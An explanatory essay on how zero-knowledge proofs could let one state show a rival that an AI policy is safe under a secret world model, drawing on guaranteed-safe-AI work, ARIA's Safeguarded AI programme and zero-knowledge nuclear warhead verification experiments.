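# Zero-knowledge proofs that an AI policy is safe under a secret world model

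## The problem: proving a policy safe without showing the world model

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic protocol in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the data behind it. Blockchains and some electronic voting systems already rely on such proofs. Governments might one day want them for a harder task, showing a rival that an AI system is safe. Suppose two rival states have agreed on a safety specification for advanced AI systems, a formal statement of which outcomes are acceptable or how likely a bad one may be. One state, the host, has to show the other, the inspector, that its AI system's policy meets the specification. The policy is the rule, often a neural network, by which the system chooses its actions. The host has checked the policy against a world model, a mathematical description of how the world responds to those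 actions, but it can't hand over the world model because its contents are secret.

Arms control offers a loose precedent. Physicists have devised a way for an inspector to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. A world model is harder to picture than a warhead, so a small example helps.

Suppose the host uses an AI system to decide how much water to release each day from a dam on a river that crosses the border. The inspector lives downstream and wants assurance that the reservoir will never overtop and flood its towns. To give that assurance, the host needs a model of the river and the dam, including how much water the snowmelt brings, how fast the gates open, and what the operators do when a sensor fails. A hostile reader could use the same model to work out which gate to sabotage, and in which week of spring.

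An AI system with wider reach needs a world model that reveals more. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) asks for a model that covers every future effect of the system and its environment that bears on the specification, and that states how uncertain each of its pieces is. In one of the paper's examples, the world model includes a threat model, an account of what an attacker can and cannot do. These requirements suggest what a rival could learn from the model. Threat models and failure modes amount to a list of vulnerabilities. Predictions of how foreign governments will react rest on intelligence about those governments, and very precise predictions hint at the sources. Repair times, fuel stocks and supply routes add up to an estimate of military capacity. The model also reveals how well its host can forecast. Wide error bars may be the most useful part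 to a rival, because they show where the host is guessing.

### World model, specification, verifier

The host can leave the world model out only if the safety property concerns just the policy's inputs and outputs. For example, anyone who has the policy can test whether it ever orders a release above 40 units a day. But they can't tell from the policy alone whether the system will ever flood the valley, because that also depends on how the world responds. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that without a world model, one can verify only relations between inputs and outputs, while most of what people mean by safety concerns what happens afterwards.

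Their framework, which they call guaranteed safe AI, therefore has three parts. The world model predicts what would follow from a given output of the AI system. The safety specification defines acceptable effects in the world model's terms. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the model. Each part has a range of levels. World models run from level 0 (none at all) through black-box simulators and models "fully audited by human domain experts" (level 3) to level 5, where the specification has to hold in every possible world. Specifications run from the gut feeling of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people want. Verifiers run from ad-hoc testing to formal proofs short enough for a human to read, and Dalrymple and colleagues count only the top three of their eleven verifier levels as strong. A level 9 verifier,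 for instance, gives a bound that the probability of failure under the model never exceeds.

A safety certificate is a mathematical object whose validity implies that the specification holds. Finding one may take a powerful and untrustworthy AI system, but nobody needs to trust that system, because the verifier can run a checker, an algorithm that decides whether the certificate is valid. For formal proofs, the checker can be a few hundred lines of human-written code.

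The dam shows how this works. Let the water level today be 60, in whole units. In the host's model, rain and snowmelt add between 0 and 6 units a day. The policy releases nothing while the level is below 80, and 20 units a day once the level reaches 80. The specification is that the level never exceeds 100. As a certificate, the host offers the range "85 or lower" and claims that the level never leaves it. The checker has to confirm that

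- the starting level lies in the range, and 60 does;
- no single day leads out of the range. From 79 or lower the worst day ends at 79 + 6 = 85. From anywhere between 80 and 85 the dam releases 20 against an inflow of at most 6, so the level falls;
- the whole range satisfies the specification, since 85 is below 100.

Logicians call such a range an invariant. The check didn't simulate any season, but its conclusion covers every sequence of weather that the model allows. It doesn't cover anything the model leaves out, so if a real storm can bring 25 units, the level can go from 79 to 104 in a day even though the certificate is valid.

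This is why people who work on guaranteed safe AI care so much about being able to read the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want it to be interpretable, and open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs. They also rely on this openness to answer the most obvious objection to their programme, that the world is too complicated to model well enough. They reply that every strategy for safe AI rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model merely makes them explicit. This is a good reply when everyone can read the model, but it is much weaker when the model is secret, because only the host can see the assumptions and it is the inspector who needs convincing.

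### From a shared model to a secret one

The early plans did not have this difficulty, because their world models were not secret. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (David "davidad" Dalrymple, 2022) sketches a process in which stakeholders build the model together. AI services draft pieces of it from scientific data. A version-control system, like those used for software, records which stakeholders have reviewed each piece, where one defers to another, and where they agree to disagree. Other services help the stakeholders write down what they want in the model's formal language. Machine learning then searches for policies that do well, and a "bargaining solver" computes what each policy is worth to each stakeholder. The solver picks a policy for which any alternative that is better for one stakeholder is worse for another. The stakeholders then read reports on the chosen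 policy and decide, perhaps by weighted majority vote, whether to deploy it.

The world model in this plan is a large set of probabilistic models, hopefully broad enough to include one close to reality. A policy passes only if its guarantee holds for every model in the set. AI systems may speed up the checking, but the design must not let them affect whether the answer is correct.

Rival states could hardly run this process with a secret model. A stakeholder who can't see the model can't work out how well a policy serves its interests, or catch a modeller who has skewed the numbers. A zero-knowledge proof could therefore replace only the step where everyone checks the guarantee. The states would have to do the joint modelling and bargaining some other way, or on a coarser model that both are willing to share.

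Dalrymple took the idea to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of an ARIA programme, described a "gatekeeper", an AI system that works out the consequences of another AI system's actions and lets it operate only within agreed limits. The hoped-for applications included balancing electricity grids, running supply chains and allocating capacity in mobile networks. One example specification in the thesis requires the probability that the AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed had it done nothing to stay below a bound.

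The thesis also had an international argument. Dalrymple modelled the powers that develop advanced AI as players who choose whether to confine it to systems with quantitative guarantees. Their choice depends on how many years of research that route takes and how much of unconstrained AI's profit it yields along the way. If players expect 30 years and 3% of the profit, as Dalrymple thought they did at the time, they are in deadlock, a game in which nobody wants to cooperate. At 13 years and 6%, they are in a stag hunt, where cooperating is each player's best move if the others cooperate too. Players in a stag hunt lack assurance about each other, and a proof of safety that leaks no secrets would supply some. This last point is an inference from the game's structure, since Dalrymple's own case rests on research time and economic return.

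Dalrymple wrote that for a model to serve as the root of trust for certification, teams of humans must audit it. If the model is a state secret, it is unclear whose teams could do this.

The programme has since changed course. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had kept beating expectations. The programme therefore dropped its plan to pay a dedicated team for machine-learning work that general-purpose models would soon do anyway. Nora Ammann, by then the programme's director, reports in the second version of *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026) that £18 million moved from that plan to software tools for formal modelling and proof. She also writes that "timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely". The programme now aims to make societies more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

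Yet the new thesis also introduces privacy as a research topic. Ammann argues that organisations must be able to share verified artefacts without losing the assurance attached to them, and sometimes without exposing sensitive information. Ammann lists zero-knowledge proofs as one existing line of work on this, alongside confidential computing (hardware that protects data even while processing it) and supply-chain security, but says all of them need further work to fit the problem. Ammann has in mind a regulator accepting a vendor's safety case. Applying the idea to two hostile governments would be much harder and goes beyond what ARIA proposes.

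Papers on verifying AI treaties discuss both zero-knowledge proofs and provably safe AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) lists zero-knowledge proofs among the techniques for confidential audits of AI workloads, but it singles out confidential computing as possibly "highly applicable" to such agreements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) has a separate entry for provably safe AI and estimates that it is 3 to 15 years from being feasible.

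### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A sudoku can illustrate the cryptography. The host claims to know the solution to a hard puzzle but doesn't want to reveal it. The host places a card with the right digit face down on every empty cell, and cards for the printed digits face up. The inspector names any one of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The host gathers its nine cards, shuffles them in plain sight and turns them all face up. If each digit from one to nine appears once, the inspector accepts that round, and the host lays out all the cards again for the next.

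An honest host always passes, a property cryptographers call completeness. A host who has no solution must have at least one faulty row, column or block on the table, so the inspector catches the fault with probability at least 1/27 in each round. The chance of passing all 500 rounds is at most $(26/27)^{500}$, which is less than one in a hundred million. The inspector therefore accepts a false statement only with negligible probability, a property called soundness.

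The inspector learns only that nine shuffled cards show the digits one to nine, which everybody already expected. Cryptographers sharpen this point with a thought experiment. Suppose someone who doesn't know the solution hears in advance which row the inspector will name. That person could stage a round that looks the same by laying suitable cards in that row and arbitrary cards everywhere else. If someone can produce everything the inspector sees without knowing the solution, then watching can't teach the inspector anything about it, which is what "zero knowledge" means. The real host doesn't know the row in advance, so the game still catches cheats.

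The cards lying face down do a job of their own. They fix the host's answer before the inspector chooses, and they don't show it. A commitment does this digitally. The host takes the secret data $W$, draws a random number $r$, and publishes a short value

$$C = \mathrm{Com}(W; r).$$

The value $C$ reveals nothing about $W$ (the commitment is hiding), and the host can't later find a different $W'$ that fits the same $C$ (the commitment is binding). Hiding requires the random number, because without it an inspector who suspected that the world model was one of a thousand candidates could compute the commitment to each and see which one matched.

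*Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name for combining the two tools, "commit-and-prove". The host first publishes a commitment, then proves in zero knowledge that the committed data has some property. In a familiar commercial version of the problem, described in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), an auditor wants to know whether an insurer's claims model is accurate, but the insurer won't show the model to anyone.

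Real systems use algebra instead of cards, and usually replace the rounds with a single message that the inspector can check alone. But in most practical systems, soundness holds only against a cheat with limited computing power. Some systems also need a trusted setup, in which public parameters are generated once from a secret that somebody must then destroy.

### The statement that the host has to prove

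With these pieces one can write down what the host would prove. Let $\pi$ be the policy, $\varphi$ the specification, $W$ the world model and $c$ the safety certificate. The target is the relation

$$\mathcal{R} = \{\,(C, \pi, \varphi)\,;\,(W, r, c)\;:\;\mathrm{Com}(W; r) = C \;\text{ and }\; \mathrm{Check}(W, \pi, \varphi, c) = 1\,\}.$$

The statement to prove is that the host knows a world model $W$, a random number $r$ and a certificate $c$ such that $W$ and $r$ open the public commitment $C$, and the checker accepts $c$ as showing that policy $\pi$ meets specification $\varphi$ in $W$. Both states see $C$, $\pi$ and $\varphi$. Only the host sees $W$, $r$ and $c$, which together form the witness, the hidden data that makes the statement true.

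The formula adapts one from *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026), which hides a software system and publishes the certificate. Splitting the system into a public policy and a secret world, and hiding the certificate too, are extensions of the paper's idea that Berrang and colleagues did not build.

The host must prove that it "knows" a suitable $W$, so the protocol has to be a proof of knowledge. With many commitment schemes, every possible $W$ has some $r$ that would open $C$. Proving only that a suitable $W$ exists would then show that some world makes the policy safe, but not that the host committed to that world. In a proof of knowledge, roughly, anyone who could rewind the host's computer and rerun it with different challenges would be able to extract the witness from it. Because the commitment is binding, the host can't know two different openings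 of it, so the extracted $W$ must be the one it committed to.

If the inspector accepts the proof, the proof's soundness implies that the host has a certificate the checker accepts for the committed model. The checker's soundness then implies that the policy meets the specification in that model. Acceptance doesn't show that the model resembles the world. A host's failure to produce a proof also doesn't show that its policy is unsafe. As Berrang and colleagues stress about their own scheme, a system may be safe even though no one has found a certificate for it.

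Such a proof is possible in principle. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed in the 1980s that, under standard assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof exists for any statement whose witness an ordinary computer can check in reasonable time. The practical work is translating the checker into equations. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) gives a translation that fits on a page. It represents truth as zero and falsehood as any positive number. The claim $s = t$ becomes $(s - t)^2$, which is zero only when the two sides are equal. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of non-negative numbers is zero only if each of them is. "Or" becomes multiplication. In the dam example, the rule that tomorrow's level $x'$ equals today's level $x$ plus inflow $w$ minus release $u$ becomes $(x' - x - w + u)^2 = 0$. The host then proves that one large expression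 equals zero without revealing the numbers in it. Inequalities such as "at most 100" need separate machinery, called range checks.

All this assumes that the checker is a plain computation that doesn't consult an outside source, such as a doctor's judgment or a laboratory test. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) proved in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that zero-knowledge verification of checks that do consult such a source, called an oracle, is impossible in general, even if both parties may compute for much longer than the check itself takes.

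The hard case is a huge table of random bits with one row for each possible secret. The host claims to know a row that is all zeros. A cheat could pick a row at random and run the honest host's program, feeding it forged oracle answers that make the row look like zeros. The inspector would receive the same messages from this cheat as from an honest host who had such a row, and could tell the two apart only by asking the oracle about the row the cheat picked. Any protocol that catches the cheat must therefore lead the inspector to the row, which reveals the secret.

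The result rules out some tempting specifications for AI policies. Dalrymple and colleagues consider defining harm by how a group of wise humans would hypothetically judge an outcome. If checking the certificate required asking real judges about secret scenarios, no general zero-knowledge protocol could cover it. The states would first have to turn the judges' opinions into a fixed formula or a trained classifier. Alternatively, the oracle could sign its answers cryptographically, and the host could prove that it has signed answers without showing them. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works, but the signer sees every question and both sides have to trust it, and rival states would not easily agree on a signer.

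### Variants

In the target relation, the policy and the specification are public and the certificate is secret. Other splits between public and secret are possible, but in every row of the table the world model is secret and the host has committed to it.

| Policy | Specification | Certificate | What the inspector learns from an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | Public | This policy is safe in the committed model; also whatever the certificate gives away |
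| Public | Public | Hidden | This policy is safe in the committed model (the target relation) |
| Hidden, with its own commitment | Public | Hidden | A committed policy is safe in the committed model |
| Public | Hidden by the host | Hidden | Next to nothing, since the specification could be empty |
| Public | Hidden by the inspector | Hidden | This policy meets the inspector's private specification |

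The dam shows why a host might hide the certificate. Suppose the inspector knows the policy and the general form of the model, but not the inflow. If the host publishes the range "85 or lower", the inspector can infer that a day starting at 79 with the gates shut must end at 85 or lower, so the model's greatest inflow is at most 6, which is the secret figure. If the host hides the range, the inspector learns only that some valid range exists below 100, which for this policy means an inflow of at most 20.

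Hiding the policy too protects trade secrets and makes the AI system harder to attack, but the inspector then needs a way to check that the committed policy is the one in use.

A specification cannot be wholly independent of the secret model, because it has to use the model's vocabulary. If two governments negotiate a specification that mentions "water level", both learn that the model contains a water level. In practice, the host would have to split the model into a public part, which names and defines the quantities in the specification, and a secret part, which contains the rules for how those quantities change. Berrang and colleagues make a similar split when they hide a system's starting states and transitions.

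In the last row of the table, both sides hold secrets, since an inspector's private list of feared outcomes may be as revealing as the host's model. This case needs a different tool, secure multi-party computation, in which two parties jointly compute a function of their private inputs and learn only the result. In theory, it works for any function that a computer can evaluate in reasonable time. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness-Guided Testing* (2026) applies it to the search for test cases that break a specification. But testing can miss failures in cases that were not tried, so a run that finds none gives a much weaker guarantee than a safety certificate.

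### What exists so far

As of December 2026, no published protocol takes a secret world model, a separate AI policy and a safety specification and produces a zero-knowledge proof that the policy is safe in that model. Several groups have built parts of such a protocol, mostly without considering the problems the others were working on.

The closest work on the policy side is by Zhong and colleagues, whose system proves that a hidden neural network is locally robust, meaning that for every input $x$ within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given input $x_0$, the network outputs the same label as for $x_0$. The system handles networks with 2.9 million parameters. But local robustness relates only the network's inputs to its outputs and does not involve a world model. The same limitation applies to *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026),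 which verifies robustness under privacy protection and matches the results of the ordinary, unprotected method.

Gabbay wants AI agents to prove that selected actions comply with a formal rulebook before carrying them out, with the option of making the proofs zero-knowledge. (Gabbay uses "policy" to mean the rulebook, not the rule by which the agent chooses actions.) For example, a booking agent could prove that a purchase respects its spending limits. Each proof covers one action and accounts for its consequences only as far as someone has written them into the rulebook. Gabbay also notes that a valid proof does not show that the rulebook was the right one.

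*Joint Lyapunov Certificates for K-Agent Generative AI Governance* (2026) contains what may be the smallest example of the right shape. A firm runs several AI agents that influence one another and regards the pattern of influence, a matrix $A$, as confidential. It commits to $A$ and to a coupling strength $\gamma$, and the proposed proof shows in zero knowledge that

$$\alpha_{\text{self}}\, I + \gamma A_{\text{sym}} \succ 0.$$

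The symbol $\succ 0$ means that the matrix is positive definite, $A_{\text{sym}}$ is the symmetric part of $A$, and $\alpha_{\text{self}}$ measures how strongly each agent settles down by itself. The inequality guarantees that the group is stable. It is deliberately stricter than stability requires, so some stable systems fail it, and a proof circuit can confirm it with a standard matrix factorisation. The scheme therefore has a secret description of dynamics, a commitment to it, and a proof that the dynamics are stable. It is still far from proving a policy safe under a secret world model, because its world is only one matrix of the agents' influence on each other, with no environment outside them.

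The closest published work is by Berrang and colleagues, partly funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Their protocol hides an entire transition system and proves that it obeys a public specification about its behaviour over time. A policy acting in a world is itself a transition system, so a host could in principle merge a simple rule-based policy with its secret model and prove the combination safe. This would work for the dam but not for a neural network controlling a power grid, because the protocol handles only discrete states and has no probabilities. Berrang and colleagues leave probabilistic and continuous systems to future work, but most of the models that two governments would argue about are both.

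## Inspecting nuclear warheads without learning their design

Past arms-control treaties between the United States and Russia limited deployed strategic weapons, and inspectors could check the limits by counting the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry them. A treaty that covered stored warheads, or required states to dismantle warheads, would need a different kind of inspection. Suppose a sealed container arrives at a dismantlement plant and the host state declares that it holds a warhead. The inspector has to make sure that the container doesn't hold a mock-up while the real warhead is hidden elsewhere, but may not open it or take an ordinary X-ray, because either could reveal the warhead's design, which is a military secret. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) adds that, on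 a widely held reading, the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids states to disclose such designs.

Physicists have proposed two kinds of radiation test. In the attribute method, the states agree on a few properties of a warhead, such as a minimum mass of plutonium, and an instrument reports whether the object has them. Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such tests from 1996 to 2002. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2012) points out that this method is weak because the host knows exactly which frauds will pass once the states have fixed the thresholds. In the template method, an instrument compares the object with a reference warhead that the inspector already accepts as real. This method is harder to fool, but it needs a detailed radiation fingerprint of the warhead, and that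 fingerprint is classified.

### Information barriers

The usual way to protect the fingerprint is an information barrier, typically a box of electronics that takes the sensitive measurement, analyses it internally and shows only a green or a red light. The host has to trust that the box leaks nothing, and the inspector has to trust that a green light reflects a genuine measurement.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, argue that whether both sides can trust the box depends on who supplies it and who has it last before the inspection. Most projects have assumed that the host would supply it. The host can then easily confirm that the box is safe, but the inspector has to examine it on the host's premises, perhaps with the host's tools.

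A workshop paper by the Princeton group, printed in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014), explains why that examination is hard. Someone could hide a malicious change in a chip during design, manufacture, assembly or shipping. The hardest changes to find alter only the chemical doping of transistors, and inspection methods of the time could not detect them. The inspector generally can't examine the box afterwards either, because it has processed classified data. A British-Norwegian project had shown that strong information barriers are possible, but the Princeton group doubted that one could satisfy two truly sceptical states.

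### The 2014 protocol

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston, 2014) proposes an inspection in which no instrument measures the secret data, so no measurement has to be hidden. The idea is easiest to see with marbles.

The host has two cups and claims that they hold the same number of marbles, but won't reveal the number. Say it is 37. The host privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. The host would have made the totals 100 whatever the secret number was, so the inspector learns nothing about it from the count.

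Now suppose the second cup holds only 30. The host can prepare one bucket with 63 marbles and one with 70, and hope that the inspector pairs them the right way. The wrong pairing gives 37 + 70 = 107 and 30 + 63 = 93. Since the inspector chooses at random, the cheat passes with probability 1/2, and no other way of filling the buckets does better. Over five rounds with fresh buckets, the chance of passing every time is

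$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{32} \approx 3\%.$$

The warhead inspection replaces marbles with neutrons. Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013), had already set out the steps:

1. The inspector picks a reference warhead at random from a site where the host deploys its weapons. The test item usually comes from storage. Both travel in sealed containers, under strict custody, to the inspection site.
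2. The two sides agree on a number $N_{\max}$, the count that a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the angles from which to irradiate the items and the detector positions to use.
4. The host, working alone, exposes the detectors to neutrons in advance. If a genuine warhead would add 400 counts at some position and $N_{\max}$ is 1,000, the host preloads that detector with about 600. The host prepares one set of detectors for each item and covers them so that nobody can read the preloads.
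5. The inspector chooses which detectors go behind the reference and which go behind the test item.
6. A generator sends neutrons with an energy of 14 MeV (million electronvolts), which penetrate heavy metal well, through each item and onto its detectors.
7. The two sides read the detectors. If the items match and the host prepared honestly, every detector shows $N_{\max}$, give or take statistical noise.

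The preload works like a photographic negative of the warhead. The measurement adds the positive image, so a genuine warhead produces a uniform grey. If the test item is a fake, part of an image remains. The host could prepare a second negative to match the fake, but would then have the same 50% chance of being caught as with the marbles.

Each detector is a tube of gel filled with tiny superheated droplets, with no electronics. When a neutron strikes a droplet, the droplet can expand into a visible bubble, which stays in place. The tube therefore adds up successive exposures, and nobody can tell a preloaded bubble from one that the measurement produced. The 2012 version of the scheme relied instead on a hypothetical counter that starts from a random value and wraps around like a clock. The inspector can test a used bubble detector because, after an honest inspection, it contains no secret,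 unlike an information barrier, which still holds the secret after the measurement and must keep it from getting out.

The random scatter in the counts must not reveal anything either. A neutron count that averages 400 typically strays from that average by about $\sqrt{400} = 20$. If the host preloaded exactly 600 bubbles every time, the totals would average 1,000 but scatter by only 20, and an inspector who saw enough of them could work back to the 400. The preload therefore has to fluctuate too, which it does if the host creates it by exposing the detector to a neutron source. Both counts then follow a Poisson distribution, and so does their sum, so the totals scatter by $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ however the thousand divides between preload and measurement. The inspector could have generated such numbers at home, which is the same argument that showed the sudoku game to be zero-knowledge.

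### A cheat's chances

The figure of 1/2 assumes that a wrong pairing always shows, but noise can hide a small difference. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, allow for this. Let $n$ be the number of items including the reference, $s$ the number of fakes among them, and $\beta$ the greatest probability that a mismatch escapes notice. The host's best plan is to prepare exactly $s$ preloads that suit the fakes, and its chance of passing a round is then at most

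$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}} + \beta\left(1 - \frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}}\right),$$

where $\binom{n}{s}$ is the number of ways to choose $s$ items out of $n$. With ten items, one fake and $\beta = 0.1$, the bound is 0.19. With only two items it is 0.55, so a cheat could survive five independent rounds about 5% of the time, not 3%.

Testing many items at once makes cheating harder. Philippe, Barak and Glaser consider 25 items and a reference. If one of the 25 is a fake and every mismatch shows, the inspector catches the host in a single round with probability 25/26, or 96%. With two fakes, the host's chance of passing drops from 1/26 to 1/325. But a host who fakes all 25 has a 1/26 chance again, because only the reference's own preload has to end up in the right place. The protocol's greatest weakness is that the host always passes if the reference is a fake too, because then $s = n$ and there is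 only one way to choose.

### Simulations and experiments

The Princeton group first tested the idea in a computer simulation, described in the 2013 paper. The target was the British Test Object, a set of nested shells about 19 cm across that engineers use to calibrate imaging systems. It contains tungsten, steel, graphite and other materials, but nothing nuclear. The simulated fraud replaced the object's 7.75 kg of tungsten with lead. With $N_{\max}$ at 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest items, readings from 60 to 65 detectors reduced the chance of missing the fraud to below 1%.

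Detecting smaller frauds takes far more neutrons. The 2014 workshop paper estimates that if the host replaces only 7% of the tungsten with lead, about half a kilogram, $N_{\max}$ may have to reach 32,000 for a 95% chance of detection. This is because noise shrinks slowly relative to the count, from about 3% of the total at 1,000 to about 0.6% at 32,000.

Measurements with 14 MeV neutrons also distinguish poorly between isotopes, and a host might want to keep its weapon-grade plutonium and hand over a poorer grade. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk at Los Alamos (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), therefore presented simulations with slower neutrons. The target was a plutonium sphere 8 cm across, and the fraudulent version contained 81.2% plutonium-239 instead of 93.7%. The difference was detectable with $N_{\max}$ at 10,000.

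In the first physical demonstration, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used a three-by-three grid of two-inch steel and aluminium cubes in place of a warhead (*Experimental Demonstration of a Physical Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015). A steel cube blocks 44% of the neutrons and an aluminium cube 27%. Seven detectors stood in a row behind the grid, with $N_{\max}$ at 154. Four honest items gave flat results. Swapping the pattern from left to right, adding a steel cube, and removing one were each obvious. When the team replaced one steel cube with aluminium, single runs did not always reveal the change, so they had to average five runs to detect it.

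The 2016 experiment ran each scenario ten times and summed the counts, which raised $N_{\max}$ to 1,191. The table gives Philippe and colleagues' results. Its last column is the probability that an honest item would deviate at least as much by chance.

| Item behind the cover | Probability under honesty |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Pattern swapped left to right | below $10^{-16}$ |
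| One steel cube added | below $10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube removed | $3 \times 10^{-16}$ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The last fraud is a borderline case, since about one honest item in 75 would look just as suspicious. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material. In all five scenarios the preload suited the reference, so the experiment tested the measurement but not the inspector's random choice.

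### Objections from Sandia

Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, held a tabletop exercise on the protocol in September 2014, with a panel covering radiation detection, cryptography and arms control. *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) presents the panel's conclusions.

The main objection concerned the reference warhead. The protocol shows only that the items are alike, which would also be true of a set of empty containers. The panel saw no way round this, so the inspector needs some independent reason to believe the reference is a real warhead. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a shorter version of the review, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues add that the reference must be present at every later inspection, and that the inspector must be sure each time that nobody has swapped it.

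One proposed solution is for the inspector to take the reference warhead from a deployed weapon. *Zero-Knowlege Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* (Goldston, 2024) describes a version in which the inspector selects several warheads from the host's active stock and the host selects others from storage. The measurements must then show that all of them are identical. The argument is that a state that depends on its missiles for deterrence has good reason to arm them with real warheads.

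The Sandia panel had considered this reply too. Picking several warheads at random from a large missile field would make it harder for the host to fool the inspector by installing a fake. Even if half the warheads in the field were fakes, five random picks would all be fakes only about 3% of the time, and a mixture of real and fake ones would fail the comparison. To have a good chance of passing with fakes, a host would have to disarm most of the field. This seems a strong answer for deployed types of warhead, but it doesn't help with a type that the host keeps only in storage.

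The panel also worried that the host prepares the preloads alone and owns the equipment. The random choice guards against preloads that differ from each other, but it doesn't prove that a real measurement took place. Blank detectors behind empty containers would give a perfectly flat result. This trick fails if the inspector also picks a genuine warhead as the reference, because the warhead would cast its shadow on a blank detector. The 2016 protocol also has both sides monitor the neutron beam with their own instruments, lets the inspector take spare detectors home to test, and puts some of the used detectors back into the beam after the inspection to show that they still work.

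The panel also worried about honest mistakes. A flat result depends on exact alignment and an exact dose of neutrons. If the generator stops halfway, a detector with a preload of 600 ends at 800 and one with a preload of 300 ends at 650, so an image of the warhead begins to appear. If the generator never starts, the inspector sees the whole preload. Even errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up over many. The inspector also can't easily ask to see the equipment reject a fake, because a rejection exposes part of the preload.

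Some of these leaks have remedies. The host can shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so the inspector learns that some counts are off but not where. The host could also check the detectors in private first, but then the inspector has to worry that the host tampered with them. Glaser and Goldston solve this with a physical commitment. Someone photographs the detectors but leaves the film undeveloped while the host checks the detectors for residual information. Once the host releases the detectors, the inspector compares them with the developed photographs.

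Repetition is another problem, because each neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours, while a cryptographic protocol can easily run hundreds of rounds. The panel thought that more than a few tens of measurements per item was unrealistic. Batches reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. The panel also noted that real states have more complicated aims than the two parties in a textbook protocol. A host might fail a test on purpose to keep others guessing about its arsenal. Third countries may also want evidence that the host and the inspector aren't colluding, but a classic zero-knowledge proof convinces only the inspector who took part.

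The panel still thought highly of the inspector's last-minute choice, which it considered useful with any kind of detector. Peter Marleau, who led the review, later devised a zero-knowledge method called CONFIDANTE, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes. *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement* (Sweany, Marleau and colleagues, 2025) presents a related system that needs no neutron generator. It counts neutrons from the two items through a patterned mask, and a count outside agreed limits means that the items differ. Over twenty laboratory trials with items that did not match, it raised the alarm about as often as the team's models predicted.

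### Later schemes, and no use so far

In *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016), Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at MIT describe a scheme that protects a warhead's design with a second secret object, an "encrypting foil" whose composition only the host knows. An X-ray beam passes through the inspected item and then strikes the foil, and a single-pixel detector records the radiation that the foil gives off. The reading depends on both the item and the foil, so an inspector who doesn't know the foil's composition can't easily work out the item's design. But the inspector can compare readings for the reference and the test item, with the same foil in place, at several random orientations.

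This kind of secrecy is a matter of degree. Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, tested a version that uses neutrons. They concede that the inspector can estimate the combined mass of the item and the filter (the counterpart of the foil), which gives an upper limit on the item's mass. Their remedy is to put one or two kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium in the filter, which makes the limit too high to be informative.

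Many readings together can also reveal information that a single reading can't, such as an object's shape. Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied the single-pixel measurement without the foil. From 1,030 simulated readings with 1% noise, they reconstructed the nested shells of simple spherical objects whose centre they knew. The result doesn't break the full MIT scheme, but treaty negotiators would have to consider how many measurements the inspector may make as well as what each one reveals.

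Others have returned to the information barrier and tried to build one that an inspector can examine. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) replaced the chips with about 500 ordinary components, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to check by X-ray. The raw detector signal passes through only 15 of them, and a row of lights displays the final count in binary. In a test that also used an encrypting foil, the device measured how strongly uranium-235 absorbed neutrons of one particular energy. The results for highly enriched and depleted uranium differed by six standard deviations.

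Kowitt and colleagues borrow a rule from the 2019 work to establish trust in the equipment. The inspector supplies $n$ copies of the instrument, and the host takes apart all but two. If two copies are rigged, the chance that both survive is $2/[n(n-1)]$, or 1 in 45 for ten copies. Kowitt and colleagues leave open how to certify the rest of the apparatus, including the detector and its power supply, and have not yet tested the device against fakes with the right material in the wrong shape.

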